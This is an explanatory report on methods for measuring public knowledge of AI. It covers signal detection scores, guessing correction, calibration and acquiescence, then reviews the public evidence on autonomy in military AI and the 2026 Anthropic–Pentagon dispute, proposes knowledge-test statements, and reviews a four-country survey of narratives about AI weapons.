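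Quotas and weights can make an opt-in sample match the population in age, sex or education, but they cannot guarantee that it matches in knowledge of AI. People who take online surveys in their spare time probably know more about computers than others of the same age and education. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* used an opt-in sample and weighted it partly by internet use, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. Using an opt-in sample matters much less in an experiment that compares two wordings, because the same kind of people see both.

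Weighting also makes estimates less precise. The Annenberg survey had 1,320 respondents and a design effect of 1.67, so it was about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,320 ÷ 1.67, or 790 people. This raised its margin of error from 2.7 to about 3.5 percentage points. The margin covers only chance variation in who ends up in the sample, not errors caused by badly worded questions or an outdated answer key.

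### Measuring the direction of error

The percentage of correct answers doesn't show whether people overestimate or underestimate AI. On a hypothetical quiz listing six things AI can do and six it cannot, a respondent who answers "can" to every item and one who answers "cannot" to every item would both score 50%, although the first overestimates AI and the second underestimates it. An average across respondents has the same limitation. The Rutgers survey asked people to judge 12 statements about AI, and the average of 48% correct could come from a public that overestimates AI, underestimates it, or guesses.

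Signal detection theory can separate exaggeration from underestimation. Psychologists first used it to study how well people tell a faint signal, such as a quiet tone, from background noise. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to apply it to any task in which people tell two kinds of thing apart. For AI, the hit rate H is the share of things AI can do that a respondent says it can do. The false-alarm rate F is the share of things AI cannot do that the respondent says it can do. A high F means the respondent exaggerates what AI can do, and a low H means they underestimate it. When a quiz has equal numbers of both kinds of item, the share correct is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, a formula also given in notes from the University of Birmingham. Because this score depends only on the difference between H and F, a respondent with high values of both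 can score the same as one with low values of both.

The theory assumes that each claim strikes the respondent as more or less plausible, and that the respondent says "can" when the plausibility passes some personal threshold. Two measures describe the result:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for a proportion of 0.5, positive above that and negative below. Sensitivity, d', measures knowledge by how much more plausible true claims seem to the respondent than false ones. A d' of 0 means the respondent cannot tell them apart. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold. It is negative when the respondent leans towards answering "can", and so towards exaggeration, and positive when they lean towards underestimation.

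Suppose a respondent says "can" to 80% of the things AI can do and to 40% of the things it cannot. Since z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.4) is −0.25, d' is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09, and c is −(0.84 − 0.25)/2, or about −0.29. This person knows something about AI but tends to exaggerate what it can do. Someone who says "can" to 60% of the things AI can do and to 20% of the things it cannot has the same d' and the same 70% correct, but a c of +0.29, which means they tend to understate what AI can do.

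The scores of the two people who gave the same answer to everything need adjusting, because z is infinite for proportions of 0 and 1. A common adjustment adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind. For the person who always says "can", H and F both become 6.5/7, or 0.93. Stanislaw and Todorov note that advocates of this method apply it to every respondent, including those without extreme rates.

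| Respondent | Share correct | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some knowledge, leans towards "can" | 70% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Some knowledge, leans towards "cannot" | 70% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| "Can" to all 12 items (adjusted) | 50% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 | −1.47 |
| "Cannot" to all 12 items (adjusted) | 50% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | +1.47 |
| All 12 items right (adjusted) | 100% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 2.93 | 0 |

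Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, apply the same measures to people judging whether news stories are real. They argue that the ability to tell true from false and the general readiness to believe probably have different causes. If so, problems with each may also need different remedies. A campaign against AI hype could make the person in the table's first row answer like the person in the second, exaggerating AI's abilities less and underestimating them more without knowing any more than before.

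The score d' is a pure measure of knowledge only if the plausibility of true claims and the plausibility of false claims both follow normal curves with the same spread, which can't be checked from binary answers alone. Individual scores are also unstable on a short quiz. With six true and six false items, one more hit can raise d' by about 0.4, so 12 items are enough to compare large groups but not to label individuals.

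The value of c also depends on the items. If the "cannot" items are all near-misses that AI will probably manage next year, and the "can" items are all widely known facts, a sensible public will seem to exaggerate what AI can do. "Older people lean further towards exaggeration than younger people on these items" is therefore a safer conclusion than "the public exaggerates".

Researchers who want to measure only knowledge can avoid the threshold by pairing something AI can do with something it cannot and asking respondents which one it can do. A general readiness to believe claims about AI does not help respondents choose, so the share of correct answers measures knowledge alone. The respondent with a d' of 1.09 would answer about 78% of such pairs correctly. The pairs do not measure whether people overestimate AI, so a study of that question still needs the other items.

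### Correcting for guesses

More people answer correctly than know the answer, because some guess right. Let k be the share who know and p the share who answer correctly. On a two-option item, half of those who don't know guess right, so p = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2p − 1. If p is 70%, k is 40%. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on political knowledge in which correcting for guessing lowered the score from 60.7% to 47.1%.

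The formula assumes that everyone who knows the answer gives it and that everyone else guesses at random between the two options. It does not account for misinformed people, who choose the wrong answer because they believe it. With m options, the formula becomes k = (mp − 1)/(m − 1). For the three-option question about language models that Battiston and colleagues asked, it gives (3 × 0.24 − 1)/2, or −14%. The share of people who know the answer cannot be negative, so the assumptions are false for that question, probably because the wrong options appealed to people.

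A less extreme failure is harder to notice. Suppose 50% of people know the answer to a two-option question, 30% firmly believe the wrong one, and 20% guess. Then 60% answer correctly, but the formula gives an estimate of only 20% who know. Researchers should use it only when most people who don't know the answer are likely to guess, and not when the survey offers "not sure", since many potential guessers will choose that instead.

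### Confidence and calibration

A question about confidence, like the one in the Illinois welfare study, helps separate the misinformed from the uninformed. Suppose 60% of respondents get each of two items wrong. If most of those who are wrong say they are certain on one item and guessing on the other, only the first item suggests that many people are misinformed.

Even so, certainty is weak evidence of a firm belief, since people in Graham's surveys who were certain of a wrong answer often wavered when he asked again. Some wrong answers were moderately stable, but denial that global temperatures have risen looked almost entirely like blind guessing, even among people who said they were certain. He therefore recommends checking each question separately. For a new set of AI questions, this means asking some respondents the same questions again a few weeks later. Graham also found that an exercise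 lasting 60 to 90 seconds made wrong answers about 40% more stable. Respondents read four descriptions of a person answering a question about the price of gas, judged how certain that person was, and then learned which level of certainty fitted best.

The simplest approach is to ask for a probability. In *Experimental Measurement of Misperception in Political Beliefs*, Carlson and Hill had people state their beliefs as probabilities and paid them small amounts for accuracy, to avoid mistaking uncertainty for error. On a question with two options, the respondent chooses an answer and then says how likely it is to be right, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain).

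These answers show how well calibrated people are, meaning how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. Researchers group the answers by stated probability and compare that probability with the share of correct answers in each group. Here are invented figures for 1,000 answers.

| Stated probability | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 208 | 52% | −2 points |
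| 75% | 400 | 248 | 62% | +13 points |
| 100% | 200 | 150 | 75% | +25 points |

Average confidence is 70% and 60.6% of the answers are correct, so these people are overconfident by 9.4 points. Because underconfidence in one row can offset overconfidence in another, researchers also average the absolute gaps, weighted by the number of answers. That gives a calibration error of 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 13 + 0.2 × 25 = 11 points. Someone who knows nothing can still be perfectly calibrated by saying 50% for every item and getting half of them right.

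Some researchers give credit only for confident correct answers. Shen and colleagues had people rate claims from 0 ("definitely false") to 10 ("definitely true") and counted only the extreme ratings as knowledge. The resulting scores correlated better with education and political participation than scores from any of the multiple-choice versions. They correlated slightly less well with interest in politics than scores from the multiple-choice version that did least to encourage guessing. People's advantage on questions that suited their party was about half as large as in that version. But this kind of scoring can be too strict. In a second survey, respondents had to give the right option a 10 and every other option a 0. On a question about one of Donald Trump's executive orders, about 79% of the people whose party was not favored by the answer were right under ordinary scoring, but only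 about 6% were right under this rule. Most of the 73% who lost credit probably had a fair idea of the answer. Researchers who use a cut-off should show results for several.

### Detecting bad answers and bad items

Yes-saying, or acquiescence, is the habit of answering "true", "yes" or "agree" whatever the question. If every item reads "AI can do X", a yes-sayer gets the same strongly negative c as someone who exaggerates what AI can do. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Without a reversed version of the statement, we can't tell how many of those people agreed out of habit.

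Researchers can detect yes-saying by giving a claim to a random half of the sample and its negation to the other half. Suppose 60% of the first group answer "true" to "AI can do X", and 60% of the second answer "true" to "AI cannot do X". The first result suggests that 60% of people believe AI can do X, while the second suggests 40%. If yes-saying is equally strong for both wordings, the best estimate is the average, 50%, and yes-saying shifts each result by 10 points.

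The size of this problem depends heavily on who answers. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports an average difference of about 15 percentage points between opposite wordings in an earlier experiment on political rumours and facts, run on the online platform Lucid. The difference was 12 points when the experiment was repeated on Lucid, but only 5 on a higher-quality panel. On Lucid, people who claimed postgraduate degrees were, surprisingly, the most prone to yes-saying, but this pattern disappeared on the better panel. Careless and fraudulent respondents apparently caused the pattern, and excluding those who failed attention checks did not fully remove it.

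Careless answers distort estimates of rare beliefs the most. If 2% of attentive people believe a strange claim about AI, and 10% of the sample answers a two-option item at random, measured agreement will be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.8%. A few percent agreement with an extreme claim is therefore not evidence that anybody believes it. AI Impacts suspects that noise from careless answers, which it calls "Lizardman's Constant", is relatively high in surveys on AI. Signs of carelessness include very fast completion, the same answer all the way down a page, and answering "true" to both a claim and its opposite.

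Other people answer to express a feeling about AI. Someone who dislikes it may say that it cannot read X-rays well and also that it already launches attacks by itself. The first answer underestimates AI and the second exaggerates it, so a single c for all items could come out near zero. Researchers can address this by calculating c separately for welcome and unwelcome abilities and comparing people who like AI with people who dislike it. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats this tendency to accept claims that suit one's views as a third quantity, apart from sensitivity and the overall threshold. Signal detection is practical in large surveys. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* applied it to pro-Russian and anti-Russian statements in a 2022 survey of 19,037 people in 19 countries.

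This pattern does not prove that people are saying things they don't believe. Shen and colleagues distinguish partisans who know the answer but deliberately give a different one from those who don't know and guess in their party's favour. Their results point mainly to guessing, and people who guess about AI may likewise follow their feelings. If paying people for accurate answers shrinks the pattern, at least some of it was not sincere belief.

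Some items fail to separate people who know more from people who know less. To check an item, researchers can rank respondents by their score on all the others and compare the top third with the bottom third. If 85% of the top third and 45% of the bottom third get it right, the item works well. If the figures are 98% and 96%, it is too easy. If both are near the level of guessing, it is too hard or too vague. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* reports that in the Allen Institute's 2021 quiz, answers on whether AI can think for itself or detect emotions as well as an adult split almost evenly between "true", "false" and "don't know". Guessing would produce an even split, but so could real disagreement about what "think" means. If the top third does worse than the bottom third, researchers should recheck the answer key, because the best-informed respondents may know about a system that the key overlooks.

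Consistency between items is not enough to show that a quiz works, because people can answer consistently without knowing the answers, either by guessing in line with their party or by saying "can" to every question. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency, runs from about 0 to 1. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, the commercial-style questions had an alpha of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the version without features that encourage guessing. But scores on the commercial-style questions had an average correlation of only 0.11 with education, political interest and participation, compared with 0.30 for the other version.

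## What is documented about autonomy in military AI

Public evidence about military AI is fairly good on what weapons can do and what the rules allow. It is much weaker on who chose the target in a particular attack, because the people who know usually work for the armed force that carried it out. Public accounts of that choice often come instead from manufacturers, enemies and anonymous officials.

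Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon can be autonomous without AI, since a radar with a few fixed rules may be enough to select and fire at targets. Autonomous weapons are therefore decades older than the current interest in AI, and a survey question about "weapons" can have a different answer from the same question about "AI weapons".

### Defensive weapons that fire automatically

The best-documented weapons that fire without approval for each shot are defences against missiles. The US Navy has fitted ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, since 1980. In its automatic mode, Phalanx searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, identifies which are threats, and fires at them. The crew decides when to switch that mode on and can stop the gun, but nobody approves each burst, because a missile skimming the sea may be only seconds away. Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system,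 also has an automatic mode. Armed forces describe these modes openly, so their existence is not in dispute.

It is harder to find out how often crews use the automatic modes. In January 2024, US officials told CNN that the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship. This is good evidence that the gun works in combat, but it doesn't by itself show which mode the crew chose.

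Patriot also shows that an automatic weapon can be unreliable. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system mistook both aircraft for missiles. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

Weapons that search for their own targets have also existed for decades. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and security policy journal *Just Security*, discusses the Israeli Harpy drone. Since the early 1990s, the Harpy has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters, which arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. People decide when and where to launch it, and the drone finds the radar.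 This is far simpler than telling a soldier from a civilian, because a working radar emits a signal that the drone can detect.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a drone attacked people by itself comes from Libya. In March 2021, a panel of experts monitoring United Nations sanctions reported on fighting there in 2020, when forces allied with the Tripoli government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon, and said that such weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

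The panel did not establish that this was the first time a machine had decided to kill someone, although many news stories treated it that way. Its sentence about the retreating troops referred to remotely piloted combat drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, without specifying which made any given attack. The panel described how the weapons had been programmed but did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The lack of a data connection doesn't show who chose the target either, because an operator may have locked the drone onto a vehicle before contact ended.

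Just Security reports that some analysts concluded from the UN panel's description that the Kargu-2 drone had been fully autonomous in Libya. STM, the drone's manufacturer, disputes this and states that a human operator carries out its precision strikes from start to finish. A manufacturer's claim about its own product is weak evidence, but the panel published no flight logs or similar records that contradict it. An answer key can therefore mark "a UN panel called the Kargu-2 an autonomous weapon" as true, but must leave "a Kargu-2 selected and attacked people by itself" unsettled.

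### Drones in Ukraine

Radio jamming is the main reason for giving attack drones in Ukraine some autonomy. A pilot flies an ordinary attack drone by watching video from its camera, and jamming often cuts the connection as the drone nears its target. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks onto its image, and the drone steers itself through the last stretch of flight even if the signal disappears.

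Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 used a more elaborate version, according to Just Security. Quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia while their operators manually selected the final groups of targets. Each drone could adjust its path after losing the radio signal, use its camera to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact. The raid certainly took place, but details of what the software did depend largely on Ukrainian accounts. According to those accounts, the drones were semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which covers weapons that engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

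The same drone can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how its crew uses it. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can carry out the whole mission while a person watches and can intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius finds a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to attack. Just Security concludes that armed forces are reportedly using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Product brochures and lists of technical features are therefore poor evidence of how much a weapon does alone in combat.

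Russia's V2U is the strongest candidate for an AI weapon in current use that chooses its own targets. Russia began using it in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds something to attack. It can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator, including where jamming blocks all radio contact. Ukrainian intelligence has better access to crashed drones than outsiders do, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Even a perfect examination of a wreck would show mainly what the drone could do, and might not reveal whether a person had already given it a target.

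The term "autonomous drones" can mean drones that steer themselves to a target chosen by a pilot, or drones that choose the target themselves. Only the second meaning fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Jungherr and colleagues write that "autonomous drones" have become an important feature of Ukraine's defence, which readers could interpret either way. A survey that asks whether "autonomous drones" are fighting in Ukraine would have the same problem.

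### Software that recommends targets

AI can also influence who dies without controlling a weapon. The Israeli military has acknowledged using a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to produce targets quickly. The military says the software extracts information from intelligence and gives a recommendation to an analyst, who compares it with their own identification. The existence of such decision-support software is well established because the military that uses it has described it.

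Accounts conflict on how carefully people check the recommendations. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about another system, Lavender. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza and was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases. They said officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

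Six officers giving the same account is stronger evidence than one, but nobody outside the military can audit their figures. A survey can therefore count it as true that target-recommendation software exists, but it needs to attribute the 20-second reviews and the 10% error rate to the officers. If the officers are right, a person still approved each strike, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, although the approval may have been a weak check.

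The United States appears to have used AI in a similar role against Iran in Operation Epic Fury, an air campaign that was under way by 28 February 2026. Jungherr and colleagues cite press reports that the strikes relied on AI-enabled target selection, which reportedly let US forces hit an unprecedented number of targets in a short time. Just Security also describes the war as an example of AI automating or advising on steps before and after someone aims and fires a weapon. Neither account describes a weapon that picked its own target. Neither gives figures that would show how much people decided, such as the share of targets that software proposed or the time officers had to review each one.

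Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, covered a September congressional hearing where witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. The article links to earlier coverage of a deadly strike on a school in Iran. AI was used in the same campaign, but that does not establish that AI put the school on a target list. To show that, investigators would have to trace the target back to the software's recommendation and find out what the people who approved it had seen.

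### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve every strike, though people often describe it as doing one or the other. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The phrase is also missing from the January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

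The 2023 text instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not say what level is appropriate. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. An officer who activates a weapon for ten minutes over empty sea might meet the standard without approving individual shots, but the same decision over a city might not meet it.

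Other requirements are more specific. The armed forces must test weapons under realistic conditions, including against enemies who try to defeat them. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for further input. Operators must have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. Lawyers must review each weapon for consistency with the law of war.

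Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, mission, targets or surroundings change substantially. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

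The exemptions cover much of what is already in service. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. Neither do operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they target objects rather than people. The Department of Defense names no products, but the description fits Phalanx well. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against objects are also exempt. The directive does not apply at all to mines, autonomous cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets may well count as a non-weapon system, in which case the reviews would not cover one of the best-documented military uses of AI.

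Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) described the revision as adding ethical principles without forbidding anyone to develop or deploy such weapons. Just Security reads the policy as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and adds that no reports state otherwise. The two readings are compatible if no such weapon has passed the reviews. But the policy sets out how to obtain approval and doesn't show whether anyone has obtained it, and the Pentagon has not directly said that it isn't deploying these weapons.

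DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the Pentagon's review process for lethal autonomous weapons, or which would. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog, which said that Pentagon weapons and projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons for recognising targets, but the finding is not evidence that any weapon attacked without permission.

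### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for faster military adoption of AI. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so any survey item about the directive should specify the January 2023 text.

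US Senator Gallego (2026) criticised the order's speed, writing to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the danger if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

Congress may put some of these requirements into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would make the existing reviews a legal requirement, require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The military would also have to record how weapons selected their targets and keep a repository of failures and near misses. These records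 could settle many of the questions above if they were made public. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach an initial operating capability by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The name is easy to misunderstand, because the mission statement in the memo is about building "unmanned capabilities", and an unmanned drone may have a pilot who controls it by radio and makes every decision. The new command is evidence that the United States wants far more drones and robots and is preparing for autonomous warfare, but it provides little evidence about how many of those machines will choose their own targets.

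### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025, the Pentagon hired Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to supply AI models for military uses. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its model Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or in fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Hegseth gave the company a few days to agree or lose its contract.

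Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different kind of reason for each refusal, according to *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (Ford, 2026). He said that AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power deadly weapons without a human in ultimate control. That is a factual claim that could stop being true if systems improve. He objected to mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, an objection that better technology would not resolve. He also accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

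Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and did not want to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". He said that Anthropic's limits could jeopardise critical operations and that the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

These statements contradict each other less than they seem to. Parnell described what the Pentagon wanted at the time, while Anthropic was concerned about what the contract would permit. Since Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons after review, a contract for "any lawful use" could cover them later without a change in the law. The directive's category of autonomous weapons is also much broader than weapons that operate "without human involvement", because it includes weapons that a person activates and supervises.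 The main argument for the Pentagon's position is that an elected government should decide how to fight and cannot depend on a supplier that might refuse in the middle of a war. The main argument for Anthropic's position is that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the government can buy from someone else. None of this shows that Claude has ever selected and attacked a target by itself.

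Officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to gain more power over its products. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one implied that the technology was a danger and the other that it was essential to national security. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

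In June, the presidential memorandum adopted the Pentagon's position in the underlying argument. It directed agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that many people consider the termination rule a response to the Anthropic dispute.

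The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the supply chain risk label unlawful retaliation. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties or bar military contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

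About four weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the label. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting, and that Anthropic was weighing its options. Appeals from California go to a different court, so the ruling did not simply reverse Lin's decision. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon that upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts. This was the position in late September, and another ruling could change it.

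### Ten statements for a knowledge test

For more than four decades, Phalanx has been able to fire without a person approving each shot. The popular claim that "no weapon acts without a human" is therefore true only in the sense that a person built the weapon and switched it on. The uses of military AI that reports describe as routine are recommendations that people approve and drones that steer towards targets people have picked. Reports of AI weapons choosing their own targets are few, and the evidence for them is disputed or one-sided, so the popular claim that "AI now chooses and kills on its own as a matter of course" is not supported either.

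The second summary could still be true of secret operations, so its wording in the table is limited to public evidence. Some respondents may answer "true" to that item because they think human approval has become a formality. A follow-up question about how carefully people check AI recommendations would identify them. The last column gives the likely meaning of a wrong answer, though a single wrong answer may be only a guess.

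| Statement | Key, December 2026 | Basis | A wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weapon in service can fire unless a person approves each shot | False | Phalanx and Patriot have automatic modes | Underestimation |
| Public evidence shows that AI now routinely chooses and kills people with no human decision | False | Reports of routine use describe human approval or human-selected targets | Exaggeration |
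| An armed force has used software that recommends targets for attack | True | The Israeli military's description of Habsora | Underestimation |
| A UN panel found that a drone in Libya had killed someone without a human order | False | The panel reported no such death | Exaggeration |
| A Kargu-2 drone in Libya selected and attacked a target by itself | Unsettled | The panel's wording is ambiguous, and the manufacturer disputes it | Not scored |
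| Ukraine has used drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot | True | Accounts of terminal guidance and Operation Spiderweb | Underestimation |
| Russia has used a drone that selects and attacks targets without an operator | Unsettled | Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U | Not scored |
| News organisations have reported that AI helped select targets for the 2026 US strikes on Iran | True | The published reports themselves | Underestimation |
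| The Pentagon's directive of January 2023 allows the US military to field autonomous weapons | True | The text requires reviews and contains no ban | A mistake about rules, not about AI |
| In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for any military purpose | False | It objected to two uses | A mistake about the dispute, not about AI |

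## What publics know about military AI

No published survey appears to ask the public whether statements like the ten above are true. Researchers have asked people which stories about AI weapons they know, and pollsters have asked what armed forces should be allowed to do. Both kinds of survey hint at what people know, mostly through the number who say they are unsure, but hardly any of the answers can be marked right or wrong.

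### Stories about AI weapons in four countries

The most detailed study is *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024). For the study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 508 adults in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. Respondents belonged to YouGov's panel and earned points for taking part. Indian respondents answered in English, so the Indian sample excludes the many people in India who don't read English. The researchers had also planned to cover China and Russia, but YouGov did not get legal approval from the authorities.

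The questionnaire had ten questions. The first five, on people's basic understanding of weaponised AI and how they picture it, came closest to testing knowledge. The article analyses only the other five, on stories and regulation, so it does not report how many people understood the subject correctly.

The stories came from a catalogue that Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal had compiled from about 300 mostly Western works of fiction and non-fiction. Bode and colleagues adapted four of them to weapons:

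- Dominance: AI makes weapons smarter and more capable, for attack and for protection.
- Uprising: a malevolent superintelligence overthrows the people who made it.
- Alienation: AI raises the question of what it means to be human and whether machines can learn it.
- Gratification: AI gives people friendship, guardianship and service.

Most respondents knew the stories. Dominance was the best known in all four countries, and gratification was the least known. Japanese respondents chose "unsure" far more often than the others, reaching 48% for gratification, while Indians and Americans chose it least often. Respondents also named dominance most often as a story that had influenced their thinking. In Japan, 34% said none of the four had influenced them, compared with 9% in India.

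Someone may know the uprising story from the *Terminator* films without believing it. The dominance story is close to a factual claim that AI makes weapons more capable, but respondents said only whether they had come across it.

When Bode and colleagues asked what the four stories left out, more than a quarter of the Indian respondents named films or other works. Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan describe these works in a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025). In *Robot*, one of the films respondents named most often, a scientist builds a humanoid robot for the Indian army. A rival fits it with a chip that makes it malicious, and it builds an army of copies and fights government troops. Anyone who took the film as a guide to real weapons would greatly overestimate their autonomy. They might also overlook software that recommends targets, because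 it looks nothing like a robot.

A few Indians mentioned the *Mahabharata*, an ancient epic. Bode and Mohan presume that they were thinking of weapons such as a divine discus that finds its target and returns to its owner. The discus is closer to current technology than the film is, because the Harpy drone also finds its own target after a person launches it.

Many respondents worried less about machines rebelling than about people misusing them or the technology failing. Bode and colleagues conclude that the *Terminator* image may be less influential than people assume. Worry about failure also fits the record better than fear of an uprising, since Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

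### "I don't know" in the four-country survey

Bode and colleagues infer an overall lack of knowledge about weaponised AI, mainly from answers to the two open questions. Asked whether the stories overlooked anything important, 43% of Japanese and 31% of French respondents said they did not know or were not sure. When asked to explain how popular culture had influenced their views on regulating such weapons, 76% of respondents in Japan, 58% in France, 50% in India and 42% in the United States answered "I don't know".

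These figures are weak evidence of ignorance about weapons. An engineer who designs autonomous drones would count among the people who didn't know if she couldn't say whether films had shaped her views on regulation. Bode and colleagues acknowledge that the questions demanded a lot of introspection and that some people may not have wanted to engage. In India, another 15% of the explanations were unusable, including some copied from websites and some apparently written by an AI model. The differences between countries are also hard to interpret. Bode and colleagues cite research suggesting that East Asians avoid extreme answers in surveys, which could make Japanese respondents seem less informed than Americans who know no more.

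A few comments contain factual beliefs. One Indian respondent wrote that the "usage of robots in warfare is unheard of still", which underestimates how much robots have been used if a self-guiding drone counts as one. A French respondent thought that the general public knew nothing about AI in warfare. These remarks don't show how common such beliefs are.

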